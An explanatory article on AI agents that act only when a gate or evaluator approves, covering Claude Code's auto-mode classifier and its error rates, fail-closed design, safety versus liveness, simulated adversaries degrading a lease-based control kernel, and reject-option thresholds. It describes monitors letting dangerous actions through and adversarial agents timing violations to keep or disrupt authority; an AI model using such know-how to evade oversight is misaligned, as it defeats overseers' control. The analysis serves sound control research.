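# Whether AI systems that stop acting when uncertain fail safely

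## What does it mean for an AI system to act only when an evaluation allows it?

Some AI systems are allowed to act only after a separate evaluator approves the action. The evaluator can be a fixed rule, a second AI model, a proof checker or a person. A component called a gate then allows or blocks the action based on the evaluator's judgement. If the judgement is negative, uncertain or missing, the system stops. This prevents some wrong actions but reduces availability, which is the share of time, or of requests, in which the system does its intended work.

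Gates matter most for AI agents, programs built on a language model that carry out a task in many steps by running commands, sending messages or moving money. A user can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but if an agent deletes the wrong database, the damage is done before the user can respond. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how agents can gauge their own reliability, identifies the problem as mistakes that agents make early, confidently and irreversibly, before any system-level checker can catch them. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has run behind a gate by default on individual and team plans since August 2026, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the same kind of check to most of its Claude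 apps.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers, and one of them, a packaging firm, sends an invoice for £4,200.

The agent reads the invoice, finds the matching purchase order and drafts a bank transfer with an amount, an account number and a reference. No money has moved yet. The draft is a proposal, and it goes to the evaluator.

The evaluator checks whether the supplier is on the approved list, the amount matches the order, and the account number is the one the company paid last time. Simple rules can handle these checks. It is harder to tell whether anyone at the company really authorised the purchase, and the company might leave that to a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories such as "allow" and "block".

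The designers have to decide what information the evaluator receives. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gate in which a classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. The designers remove the agent's commentary so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. An invoice gate built this way would receive the company's instructions and the drafted transfer, but not the agent's explanation of why a changed account number is nothing to worry about. The drawback is that if the user never mentioned a particular job number, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

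If the verdict is favourable, the gate releases the transfer to the bank. If not, the transfer does not happen and the decision passes to a fallback, which may be a person, a simpler system or nothing. Claude Code uses several fallbacks in turn. A refused action first returns to the agent with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path without trying to get round the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and a human decides. If the agent is running unattended, the process ends instead. For the invoice, the fallback is a clerk in the accounts department, and there is effectively no fallback when the clerk is on holiday.

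Many steps don't need a verdict. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files freely and edit files inside the project, since the user can review and undo those edits. It runs the classifier only on actions that could do real damage. The invoice agent could likewise open emails and search the order book without a verdict.

### Four outcomes, and who pays for them

An invoice is either genuine or forged, and the gate either passes the payment or blocks it.

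| | Genuine invoice | Forged invoice |
|---|---|---|
| **Gate passes the payment** | Correct pass: the supplier gets its money, and the company bears the small cost of the check. | False pass: the company loses the money, perhaps for good. |
| **Gate blocks the payment** | False block: the supplier waits, the clerk has to sort it out, and the company may owe a late fee. | Correct block: the company keeps its money and spends some of the clerk's time. |

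A false pass hurts the company, which chose the gate and can adjust it, whereas a false block first hurts the supplier, which had no say in the design.

An evaluation that blocks fewer harmless actions usually lets through more dangerous ones. Claude Code's classifier has two stages, and Anthropic measured the errors after each. The fast first stage, told to block when in doubt, blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and let through 6.6% of a set of dangerous actions that agents had attempted. A slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first flags. With both stages running, the share of harmless actions blocked fell to 0.4%, and the share of dangerous actions let through rose to 17%. The 17% is based on only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

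Anthropic can tolerate the remaining false blocks because the agent usually needs only one retry after each. If every false block ended the session, even a 0.4% rate would be a serious problem on long tasks. A false block is harder on a small supplier waiting for £4,200 than on an agent that can try another command, so an error rate that is acceptable for a programming tool may be too high for a payments desk.

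The kind of evaluator also changes the mix of errors. Human evaluators can be poor at catching dangerous actions. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one routine permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little at stake, which probably made them less careful than an engineer guarding a live system. But real users approve 97% of the requests they see, and they probably don't read each one closely.

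A proof checker errs in a different direction. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) describes systems in which a certifier tries to prove that no small change to an input, within a set limit, could alter a neural network's answer. The system gives the answer only if the certifier finds a proof. Otherwise it abstains, meaning that it declines to answer that case, and the fallback takes over. A sound certifier never certifies an answer that such a change could flip. But exact checking is infeasible for large networks, so practical certifiers approximate, and their only errors about stability are false blocks, in which they reject answers that were in fact stable. A proof of stability doesn't show that the answer is correct, because a network can give a stable answer that is wrong.

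### When no verdict arrives

An evaluator can also fail to answer. Suppose the invoice evaluator has ten seconds to respond and its server is down. A fail-closed gate treats the missing answer as a refusal, so it blocks every payment until the server recovers, including those to genuine suppliers. A fail-open gate treats it as approval and pays every invoice, including forged ones. The two terms describe only what happens when a verdict is missing, so a fail-closed gate still pays a forged invoice if the evaluator confidently approves it.

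Claude Code fails closed. Anthropic's list of error messages for the tool includes a notice that auto mode "could not evaluate this action and is blocking it for safety".

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, lets its operators choose what happens when a check fails to run. They can attach an outside checker, called an admission webhook, that examines requests to create, change or delete parts of the system. According to Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices*, the default is to reject a request if the checker times out or crashes, so compliant requests may fail while the checker is down. For webhooks that modify requests, the guide recommends letting requests through if the webhook fails and having a separate, later validating step inspect the result. A company could similarly let drafts past a broken evaluator, provided that the bank ran its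 own check before releasing any money.

A fail-closed design can also block its own repair. In an example from the same guidance, a checker admits new program instances only if they carry a certain label, and the checker's own instances lack it. When the machine running the checker becomes unhealthy, Kubernetes tries to start a replacement elsewhere, but the checker instance still running rejects it. An operator can still exempt the checker from its own rule, so this is reduced availability and not yet collapse. A system collapses when it keeps acting without valid evaluation or permanently loses the ability to return to valid operation.

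### Safety and availability as separate attributes

Engineers who study dependable computing have long distinguished availability from safety. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines availability as "readiness for correct service" and safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. A system can have either without the other. An agent that pays every invoice is highly available, but it is unsafe if forged invoices are large enough to ruin the company. An agent that has stopped paying makes no wrong payments, but its service has failed by the paper's definitions, because an outage is any period of incorrect service, "including no service at all".

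Availability and safety need different measures. The severity of an outage can be judged by how long it lasts, and the severity of a safety failure by whether lives are in danger. Buyers can set a figure for availability on its own. The planned replacement for the ageing US air traffic control system began with a limit of three seconds of complete outage a year, which a new contract in 1994 relaxed to five minutes. Avižienis and colleagues give availability and safety as an example of attributes that conflict and require a trade-off. This conflict appears at a gate, where a stricter setting usually stops both more forgeries and more honest suppliers.

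In dependable computing, a fail-halt system is one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, only halts. A fail-safe system is one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, meaning that the harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service. In a catastrophic failure, the harm is orders of magnitude greater. A gate that blocks whenever it lacks a clear verdict pushes an agent towards fail-halt behaviour. The agent is also fail-safe only if halting does little damage, which depends on whether it stops in a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without causing unacceptable harm. A payments agent can probably halt safely for an afternoon, but a two-month halt may not be safe if a small supplier runs out of cash in the meantime.

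### Why a system that does nothing can pass the test

Computer scientists who prove programs correct make a similar distinction. Lamport (1977) argued in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that such a proof must establish two kinds of property: a safety property, that something will not happen, and a liveness property, that something must happen. Surfing Complexity's *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024) introduces the terms with traffic lights. Safety requires that two crossing roads never both have green, and liveness requires that a red light eventually change, so a light stuck on red violates liveness but not safety.

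Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They model one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, σ = s₀s₁s₂…, repeating the final state forever if the program ends. A property P is a set of such runs, namely the ones that comply. Write σᵢ for the first i states of σ. Then P is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so beyond repair at some identifiable point:

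if σ ∉ P, there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every continuation β.

P is a liveness property if no finite stretch of events can rule out compliance:

for every finite sequence α there is a continuation β such that αβ ∈ P.

"No money ever goes to an unapproved account" is a safety property, because once such a payment has been made, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. "Every genuine invoice eventually gets paid" is a liveness property, because the payment could still come however long the supplier has waited. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A full specification of the invoice agent's job therefore divides into what it must never do and what it must eventually do.

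An agent that never pays anyone satisfies the rule about unapproved accounts, because its list of payments is empty in every state of its run. The same argument works for any rule that the agent could break only by acting. Lamport makes this point in the tutorial *Session 9 Liveness* about mutual exclusion, the requirement that two processes never enter a critical section of a program at the same time. An algorithm in which no process ever enters satisfies that requirement trivially. However, the agent that never pays violates the liveness property, because the packaging firm waits forever.

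A system that does nothing satisfies rules that only forbid bad actions, but it can still violate other safety properties. The common shorthand that a system which just sits there satisfies all safety properties, found in the software newsletter Computer Things, therefore goes a little too far. Lamport points out that a requirement with a deadline is a safety property, because a finite stretch of the run is enough to show that the deadline has passed. An idle agent breaks the requirement "Every genuine invoice gets paid within 30 days" on day 31. Alpern and Schneider also count freedom from deadlock as a safety property; in a deadlock, processes block one another and none can proceed. An owner who wants to count inaction as a violation can write a time limit into the specification, though many lists of prohibited actions contain none.

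"Safety" also has a different meaning here than in dependability engineering. First-come-first-served is a safety property in the formal sense, although serving someone out of turn is rarely catastrophic. Conversely, a medical device that switches itself off may kill the patient without breaking any rule about forbidden actions.

A gate is also limited in what it can enforce. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* shows that a monitor whose only power is to halt a running program can enforce safety properties at most. A simple gate has the same limit, so it can block a payment to a forger but cannot make the agent pay an honest supplier. A monitor that can also insert its own actions can enforce more. A good fallback adds a similar ability when the clerk picks up the blocked invoice and pays it. Without a fallback, the agent can obey every prohibition its owners wrote down and still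 leave suppliers unpaid, even though the company deployed it to pay them.

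## How does reduced availability differ from collapse?

A payments agent that stops but can start again has only reduced availability. Collapse is worse for the company, because the agent either keeps paying after its evaluator has broken or stops and can never be restarted. In January 2026 the Axionic Agency Lab, a project on the theory of AI alignment, produced a series of papers on this difference, written by David McFadzean with the language model ChatGPT 5.2 credited as co-author. Their main claim is that, with a suitable architecture, attackers of limited power can reduce a system's availability, sometimes drastically, but cannot make it collapse.

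A reader called morningstar-daemon has posted detailed notes on the series online. *Axionic Papers* (2026) describes them as working notes and refers readers to the Lab for the authoritative version. They cover 78 papers, most of which morningstar-daemon read in about three days. The reader is probably an AI agent, since morningstar-daemon's *Axio Archive Study* (2026) gives its method as "sequential sub-agent study" and calls a set of posts about joint human and AI thinking "my origin story". The notes describe the experiments in enough detail to examine them, but sometimes give inconsistent figures for how many simulations the project ran.

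### Acting without authority, and losing authority for good

The project uses "collapse" for two failures that are close to opposites: agency collapse and terminal failure.

In agency collapse, a system loses control of its own decisions but keeps issuing commands. *Alignment After Agency* (morningstar-daemon, 2026) summarises an essay that contrasts this with misaligned agency, in which a system coherently pursues the wrong goals. According to the overview *Sequence 12* (morningstar-daemon, 2026), a collapsed system has lost coherent authorship, interpretive grounding and evaluability. In other words, its actions no longer come from a process that anyone could inspect and hold to a standard. A payments agent behind a fail-open gate is in roughly this position when its evaluator crashes and the transfers continue.

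The essay proposes making authority a property of the surrounding system. That system withdraws authority when its integrity conditions fail, whether or not the agent agrees. The essay accepts failures that are explicit, bounded and recoverable. It contrasts this with the tradition of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which, on the essay's account, requires an agent to stay coherent through every change and treats a loss of coherence as terminal.

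The experimental papers count terminal failures, in which authority lapses and never returns. They call this state absorbing, a term from the mathematics of random processes for a state that a process can enter but never leave. The payments company would suffer a terminal failure if its rules barred every agent from paying and barred anyone from changing the rules.

Lamport's distinction between safety and liveness separates agency collapse from terminal failure. Agency collapse violates the safety property that no component acts without a valid evaluation. Terminal failure violates the liveness property that every lapse eventually ends. A design can avoid one failure and still suffer the other. A fail-open gate does not lock itself shut when its evaluator breaks, but it then allows action without a valid evaluation. A scrapped machine can no longer act without authority, but its lapse never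 ends. The project's simulations counted terminal failures, so their main result is evidence about liveness.

### Leases, checks and lapses

The simulated system grants authority for limited periods called leases. Leases are common in distributed computing, where several machines must agree on which one is in charge. *PaxosLease* (Trencseni, 2025) describes a basic version in which a machine becomes master for a fixed number of seconds, then loses the role unless it can extend the lease, even if it is healthy. This limits how long a faulty master can stay in charge, but it can also slow recovery. *LeaseGuard* (Demirbas) describes an older protocol in which the other machines do not vote for a new leader until the old leader's lease expires, even if the old leader has crashed.

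In McFadzean's design, a small trusted component called the kernel grants the leases. Each lease specifies a scope, a duration and the conditions for revoking it, according to morningstar-daemon's notes on *Authority After Reflection* (2026). The kernel checks only whether the agent has stayed within the lease's terms, and does not pursue outcomes or try to understand the agent's reasoning.

Simulated time runs in periods called epochs. The notes on *Epistemic Noise Tolerance in Constitutional Governance* (morningstar-daemon, 2026) describe how authority comes and goes. Suppose the payments company used the same scheme, with one epoch per week and a lease of several weeks:

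1. During the week, the agent pays invoices.
2. At the end of the week, the kernel checks a fixed list of commitments, such as "every payment has a matching order", and records a pass or a fail.
3. Failed weeks build up a failure streak. When the streak reaches a limit, the agent is no longer eligible for another lease.
4. When the lease ends, the kernel grants a new one to an eligible candidate. If there is none, authority lapses and nobody pays invoices.
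5. During the lapse, the kernel reduces the failure streaks at a fixed rate. Once a candidate's streak is short enough, it becomes eligible again.

Recovery therefore depends only on time. During a lapse, the agent does nothing, the kernel evaluates nothing, and nobody has to find out what went wrong. The notes call this an amnesty. It protects against permanent lockout, but it also returns authority to an agent that may be as faulty as before. In an August 2026 Internet-Draft (a working document submitted to the body that develops internet standards), Zagarella instead proposes that requirements tighten immediately after a failure and relax only after sustained success. A company that wants evidence of a repair would probably prefer this rule, but an agent that cannot act at all cannot build a record of success.

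A gate like the one in the invoice example checks each transfer before it happens, but the kernel's commitment check evaluates a whole epoch after it ends, so the agent can do a lot before it is checked. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* describes the general problem that authority valid when issued may no longer be valid when the agent uses it. In McFadzean's design, an agent can keep acting even after it fails a check, because eligibility determines only who may hold the next lease and the current one still has to run out. In notes on *Observable-Outcome Reactivity Is Insufficient to Defeat Constitutional Survivability*, morningstar-daemon (2026) reports that one simulated adversary was already ineligible for most of the epochs in which it held authority.

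### Three tests of survivability

The project calls a system survivable if its availability stays bounded above zero, it recovers reliably, and its lapses have a bounded length (morningstar-daemon's notes on *Intentional Fixed Misuse Is Insufficient to Defeat Constitutional Recovery*, 2026). In these papers, "availability" means the share of time in which some component holds authority, whether or not that component does any useful work.

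The tests overlap. Suppose that every spell of authority lasts at least G epochs and every lapse lasts at most L epochs. Then, over a long run,

availability ≥ G / (G + L).

If spells last at least one epoch and lapses last at most ten, for example, availability cannot fall below 1/11, or about 9%. A designer who can guarantee both limits has therefore passed all three tests.

The limit on lapses also makes the claim testable. If the claim is that no lapse lasts more than ten epochs, a single lapse of eleven would refute it.

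None of the tests requires a useful level of availability. A system that held authority 1% of the time could pass them if it kept returning to that level on schedule.

### What the simulated attacks did to availability

The project began with random errors in the evaluation. In these simulations the kernel checked the commitments correctly, and a random process then flipped some of the results. With 10% noise, an agent that would normally pass about 12% of its checks held authority 80.5% of the time. An agent that would normally pass about 51% held it 99.5% of the time. The project then raised the noise for this second agent:

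| | 30% noise | 50% noise | 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with authority | 90.3% | 80.9% | 77.5% |
| Longest lapse, in epochs | 10 | 15 | 20 |

The project had defined denial of service as a lapse of more than 50 epochs, and no run reached that point.

morningstar-daemon presents these results as evidence of robustness, but the 80.9% figure can also be understood as a warning. Suppose an agent truly keeps a commitment with probability p, and noise flips the recorded result with probability q. The chance that the kernel records a pass is

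p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

When q is one half, this equals one half for every value of p, so the record contains no information about the agent's behaviour. Some flips in the simulation hit a result that had already been flipped, so a little information may have remained. But the system still spent about four-fifths of its time acting on a nearly worthless evaluation. That resembles agency collapse, although the simulation recorded no terminal failure.

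The notes on *Epistemic Interference Is Insufficient to Defeat Constitutional Recovery* (morningstar-daemon, 2026) describe the next simulations, 260 runs that used errors with more structure. In some of them, the project flipped the kernel's final verdict with a probability of up to 2%. Availability was lowest at a flip probability of about 0.5%, where it fell by 3.4% to 57.8%. At 2% it was slightly higher, at 58.5%, because frequent short lapses had replaced rare long ones.

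In other runs, the project corrupted the result for one of three commitments up to 10% of the time, and availability did not change. The agent passed a check only if all three results were positive, and the other two were almost never positive together, so the corrupted result hardly ever mattered. morningstar-daemon points out that requiring every commitment to hold biases the system towards withholding authority. But since those two results were almost never both positive, the agent must have failed nearly every check, and it still held authority more than half the time.

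This may explain the strangest result in the interference runs. When the project continuously flipped results 20% of the time, availability rose by 14% to 73.9%. The notes attribute the rise to interference that synchronized with the recovery clock and forced quick resets. A simpler explanation could be that the flips raised availability by making the evaluation less accurate. If an agent fails nearly every check, most random flips turn a deserved fail into a pass, and each false pass helps the agent keep its authority.

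The project also gave the adversaries feedback on their actions. In 50 runs, adversaries used a fixed table to choose their next action based on what had happened in the previous epoch. In nine out of ten runs per configuration, the pattern of authority was bit-for-bit identical to the pattern with no adversary. The feedback arrived only after the kernel had granted or withheld authority, so the adversaries had little chance to exploit it. These runs are weak evidence of resilience, because the attacks mostly had no effect for the system to resist.

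Adversaries with a memory did much more damage, reducing availability to as low as 17.57% (morningstar-daemon, 2026, notes on *Exercised Internal State Is Insufficient to Defeat Constitutional Survivability*). The last simulations added adversaries that could adjust their behaviour during a run, and the lowest availability was 10.19% (morningstar-daemon, 2026, notes on *Bounded State and Bounded Learning Are Insufficient to Defeat Constitutional Survivability*). The project ran each configuration with ten seeds, the starting numbers that fix the random events in a simulation.

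| Adversary | Behaviour | Mean time with authority |
|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | 66.57% |
| Periodic, 50 epochs | Submits an invalid commitment every 50 epochs | 40.26% |
| Periodic, 100 epochs | Submits an invalid commitment every 100 epochs | 17.57% |
| Phase locker | Submits an invalid commitment whenever the recovery clock enters a new phase | 20.94% |
| Edge oscillator | Changes its behaviour only when one failure away from ineligibility | 99.9988% |
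| Timing learner | Tries 16 attack timings and favours those that seem to work | 17.70% |
| Sustainment learner | Learns when to do the minimum, submit an invalid commitment or do nothing | 40.15% |
| Strategy mixer | Shifts its weight among five fixed strategies according to results | 10.19% |

No run ended in terminal failure, and under attack the system recovered within ten epochs. The edge oscillator beat the baseline because the situation that would trigger its attack came up only about once in 60,000 epochs. The rest of the time, it behaved better than the ordinary agent, which often failed its checks.

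Attacking every 100 epochs did more damage than attacking every 50. The notes attribute this to the rarer attacks landing at more damaging points in the recovery cycle. That explanation seems incomplete. At 17.57% availability, the system lacks authority for about 82 of every 100 epochs. If no lapse lasts longer than ten epochs, there must be at least nine lapses for every attack, and most of them must have begun without a new attack.

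The strategy mixer pushed availability down to 10.19%, almost as low as it could go. At that level, with lapses of at most ten epochs, each period of authority lasted little more than one epoch on average. But the mixer may not have learned much. The entropy of its choices, which measures how evenly it spread them, was 2.322 bits. That is about the maximum for five options (log₂ 5), so it used its five strategies about equally often. The timing learner ended up valuing all 16 timings the same. An attacker that learned which timings do the most harm might cause longer or more frequent outages than either program.

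According to morningstar-daemon's notes on *Sovereignty Under Adversarial Pressure* (2026), when McFadzean later put a language-model agent under pressure from incentives, claims of authority and bureaucratic friction, the pressure again lowered the agent's availability without redirecting its choices.

### How much the absence of terminal failures proves

From the runs with memory and learning, the project calculated that the chance of terminal failure in a single run was probably below about 3.3%. The calculation is a standard one. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

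(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

With 90 runs, p comes to about 3.3%.

The count of 90 runs is uncertain. The results table has eight configurations of ten seeds each, or 80 runs, which would raise the bound to about 3.7%. The other papers have 260 runs for structured interference, 130 for fixed misuse and 50 for adversaries that react to outcomes. The paper on adversaries with memory lists five configurations of ten seeds, or 50 runs. The learning paper repeats all five results exactly, so it probably reuses the same simulations. The notes on the closing paper, *Architectural Survivability Under Adversarial Pressure* (morningstar-daemon, 2026), give a total of about 90 runs for all these papers together, which cannot be right if the interference paper alone had 260.

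How the project pooled the runs matters more than the exact count. The 3.3% figure applies to every kind of run only if the risk of failure was the same with no adversary, with the nearly inert edge oscillator and with the strategy mixer. If the risks differ, the figure limits only their average. The ten runs with the strategy mixer had no failures, which gives an upper bound of about 26% for that adversary alone.

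The runs may not be independent either. The simulations of reactive adversaries evidently used the same seeds with and without an adversary, since the project could match the results bit for bit. If the learning simulations also reused seeds this way, the 90 runs contain fewer than 90 separate sets of random events.

The design also gives a reason to expect no terminal failures in any number of runs. A lease is finite, so an agent's failure streak is finite when a lapse begins. The kernel then reduces the streak at a fixed rate, and the design gives the agent no way to stop this. Every lapse must therefore end, after a number of epochs that a designer could calculate in advance. The adversaries had no access to the kernel, so they could cause a terminal failure only if the software had a bug or the description of the design left something out. The simulations are useful for finding such bugs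 and for measuring how low availability can go. A proof from the kernel's rules would be stronger evidence than 90 successful runs that authority always returns.

The proof would hold only while the kernel remained intact. The project calls the limit of its result the Architectural Sovereignty Boundary. According to morningstar-daemon, an attacker could cross it by understanding what the commitments mean, by coordination or persuasion, by influencing the kernel, or by modelling itself as an agent. Every simulated adversary worked alone, so it is still an open question whether several could prevent recovery by taking turns.

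These exclusions cover much of what a real attacker would try. Someone who wanted to disable the payments agent could persuade an administrator to change the lease rules, or exploit a badly worded commitment, which requires knowing what the commitment means.

### Harm while the agent holds authority

Availability and terminal failure measure whether authority exists, but they don't measure how an agent uses it. The simulations of fixed misuse show how far the existence of authority and its use can diverge.

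In those simulations, the project gave control to agents that misbehaved according to a fixed plan, whatever the consequences. One agent always broke the same commitment. At the payments company, this agent would break the same rule every week it was in charge. It failed its checks, became ineligible, lost its authority, waited for the amnesty and began again. It held authority about 59.8% of the time, or about three epochs for every two epochs of lapse, compared with 63.8% for the baseline. morningstar-daemon describes permanent violation as something the recovery process can "absorb".

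Other agents kept their commitments only at regular intervals. An agent that kept them every fourth epoch held authority 99.67% of the time, apparently because the good epochs stopped its failure streak from reaching the limit. When the interval was five epochs or more, availability fell to between 81% and 82%, still above the baseline.

A rough measure of exposure to harm is the share of all epochs in which an agent both holds authority and breaks a commitment. If the compliant epochs are spread evenly over the time in office, the figures are:

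- always breaks a commitment: 59.8% × 1 = 59.8%
- complies in every fourth epoch: 99.67% × 3/4 ≈ 74.8%

The agent that occasionally complied broke its commitments in more epochs than the agent that never complied, because it was never out of office for long. Yet the project's availability figures rank it as one of the most successful cases. The strategy mixer, which the project treats as the strongest attack, could have broken commitments while holding authority in at most 10.19% of epochs. Comparing agents by the number of epochs with broken commitments treats every breach as equally bad, although a single forged transfer could matter more than a hundred missing reference numbers. But this comparison is closer to what the company and its suppliers care about than the share of time in which somebody is in charge.

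The kernel checks whether formal conditions hold and limits how long any agent can keep its authority. The project does not claim that the kernel prevents harmful actions. The notes on structured interference use "zombie executive" for an agent that stays in charge while the evaluation is blind. morningstar-daemon reports the view that such an executive is still better than one that nobody can remove, and that whether it is acceptable depends on the application. Withdrawing a lease does not reverse what the agent has already done, so a company that loses money to a forger in week one does not recover it when the lease ends in week four.

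The project's definition of harm would exclude that loss. The notes on *Architectures for Semantic-Phase–Safe Agency* (morningstar-daemon, 2026) define harm as pushing another agent irreversibly out of the range of mental states in which it remains the same agent. Suffering and violated preferences do not count. The same paper proposes a check closer to an ordinary gate, in which an agent must declare the expected impact of any action that is not trivially reversible, and the system treats uncertainty about reversibility as a sign of danger. It also concedes that no such architecture can stop a single undetectable, irreversible act that delivers all its benefit at once. The availability figures provide no evidence about how often the declarations would be wrong.

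Leases reduce exposure compared with permanent authority. An agent that always broke a commitment and could never lose its position would break it in every epoch, and the kernel reduced that to about 60% of epochs. This didn't require the agent's cooperation or anyone noticing the problem. A shorter lease, a lower limit on failures or a slower amnesty would probably reduce exposure further, but would make lapses longer or more frequent. The random-noise experiments did not vary the failure limit or the recovery interval, so they cannot show how large that effect would be.

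### Survivability without usefulness

A system can pass all three tests and still be of little use. Even with no adversary, authority was absent for more than a third of the time in the main simulations. morningstar-daemon acknowledges that availability of around 17% would be unacceptable for most deployments, and according to the notes on fixed misuse, repeated lapses may feel like denial of service to users. The closing paper claims that the architecture preserves survivability, but not that it preserves availability or usefulness, or that the system is aligned. The notes on *Kernel Non-Simulability and the Stasis Regime* (morningstar-daemon, 2026) describe a similar result from an earlier experiment by the project, in which agents did not break under strict accountability rules but lost the ability to change themselves.

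The project also assumes that the system's surroundings can survive temporary inaction. morningstar-daemon states that when the safety of a real-time process depends on continuous control, a lapse is itself a failure. The notes on *Alignment After Agency* leave open whether the whole approach works for surgical robots and nuclear plants.

Even where a pause is tolerable, its length matters, and the simulations measure it in epochs, which have no fixed length in the real world. Ten epochs of a minute each would hardly trouble the packaging firm waiting for its £4,200. If the company checked its agent's commitments once a month, the same ten-epoch lapse would keep the firm waiting for ten months, and it could go bankrupt before the payments agent recovered on schedule.

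## How should the cost of stopping be weighed against the cost of acting wrongly?

A payments agent that never stops will eventually pay a forger, but if it stops at the slightest doubt, it will leave legitimate suppliers unpaid. The level of doubt at which it should stop depends on what the company gains from a right payment, what it loses from a wrong one, and what a stop costs. Designers can easily forget the cost of a stop, which has the same effect as setting it to zero.

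Let B be the benefit of a right action, H the harm of a wrong one, C the cost of stopping, and p the probability that the action is wrong. The expected values are:

- acting: (1 − p)B − pH
- stopping: −C

Acting is better when (1 − p)B − pH > −C, which rearranges to

p < (B + C) / (B + H).

The right-hand side is the threshold, the risk of error below which the agent should act. Suppose paying a genuine invoice on time earns the company a discount of about £42, and paying a forged one loses £4,200. In units of about £42, B = 1 and H = 99.

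| Cost of a stop | Threshold |
|---|---|
| C = 0 | 1% |
| C = 9 (about £380) | 10% |
| C = 99 (about £4,200) | 100% |

In the last row, C equals H. Stopping is then as bad as the worst result of acting, and acting might still go well, so stopping is never the safer choice.

The formula counts C as a cost of every stop, even one that blocks a forgery. This is correct if the harm comes from the system being off, but a late fee is due only if the invoice was genuine. If stopping costs C only when the action would have been right, the threshold becomes (B + C) / (B + C + H), which is 9.2% for C = 9 and only about 50% for C = 99. The result also depends on whether the designers count the supplier's losses as well as the company's.

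*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule in which C, the cost of abstaining, can differ for each case, so an invoice from a fragile supplier could have a higher threshold than one from a large firm. The cost can also change from hour to hour. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models a system that refers risky tasks to people, where each referral costs a direct fee plus the congestion it adds to the queue. The best policy is a single risk threshold that depends on the current state of the queue. If the clerk already has 200 blocked invoices to review, blocking another one costs more, and the gate should probably accept more risk.

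### Chow's reject option

Decades before AI agents, Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) presented an optimum version of this rule for pattern-recognition systems that can reject a case instead of classifying it. In the usual statement, the penalty is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong answer and λ for a rejection. The system should answer when its most likely label has a probability of at least 1 − λ. This is the formula above with B = 0, H = 1 and C = λ, which gives a threshold of λ. With two possible labels, rejection is worthwhile only if λ is below one half, because a system that always picks the likelier label is wrong at most half the time.

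A system can apply the rule without knowing the exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a rejection cost of 0.2. The system should give the positive label whenever that label's probability exceeds 0.8, so it doesn't need to know whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

The system must still place each case on the correct side of the threshold, which is hard when the threshold is 1%. The company would need about 300 correct payments in a row, all with similar risk, before it could be 95% confident that the risk was below 1%. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

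DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, applied the same reasoning to language models that either act on a prediction or refer it to a person. They proved that a constant bias in a model's confidence raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. Suppose C = 9 and the invoice evaluator underestimates every risk by five percentage points. The gate then passes payments with true risks of up to 15%. At 15%, acting has an expected value of −14, compared with −9 for stopping. *Act or Escalate?* also reports that the thresholds implied by models' behaviour vary widely, so a company cannot assume that an agent's threshold matches the company's costs.

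### Risk and coverage

A gate's error rate means little without its coverage, the share of cases on which it lets the system act. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, defined the two quantities together. Selective classification is their term for classification with the option to abstain. If f is the classifier, g(x) is the probability that the system answers case x, and ℓ is the loss from an answer, then

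coverage: Φ = E[g(x)]

risk: R = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / Φ.

Risk is therefore the average loss on the cases that the system accepts. A risk-coverage curve plots this average at each level of coverage.

Suppose the invoice evaluator sorts 1,000 drafted payments into four groups by their risk of being wrong: 600 at 0.5%, 250 at 2%, 100 at 12% and 50 at 60%. In total, 50 payments are wrong. The last three columns give the company's net result in units of about £42.

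| Payments the gate passes | Coverage | Risk | C = 0 | C = 9 | C = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100% | 5.0% | −4,000 | −4,000 | −4,000 |
| All but the riskiest 50 | 95% | 2.1% | −1,050 | −1,500 | −6,000 |
| All but the riskiest 150 | 85% | 0.9% | 50 | −1,300 | −14,800 |
| Only the safest 600 | 60% | 0.5% | 300 | −3,300 | −39,300 |
| None | 0% | no payments to measure | 0 | −9,000 | −99,000 |

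The best coverage is 60% when stopping is free (a 1% threshold), 85% when C = 9 (a 10% threshold) and 100% when C = 99 (a 100% threshold).

Each further step of caution prevents fewer errors. Blocking the riskiest 50 payments prevents 30 wrong ones, blocking the next 100 prevents 12, and blocking the next 250 prevents only 5. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) gives the general relationship, which goes back to Chow, that the slope of the curve relating errors to rejections equals the rejection threshold. At the best setting, the expected saving from blocking the last case only just covers the cost of the stop.

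At zero coverage, the formula for risk divides zero by zero, so the risk is undefined, but in practice people count it as zero because the system has made no errors. El-Yaniv and Wiener note that a system can trivially achieve zero risk by rejecting everything. Similarly, an agent that never pays anyone never makes a prohibited payment.

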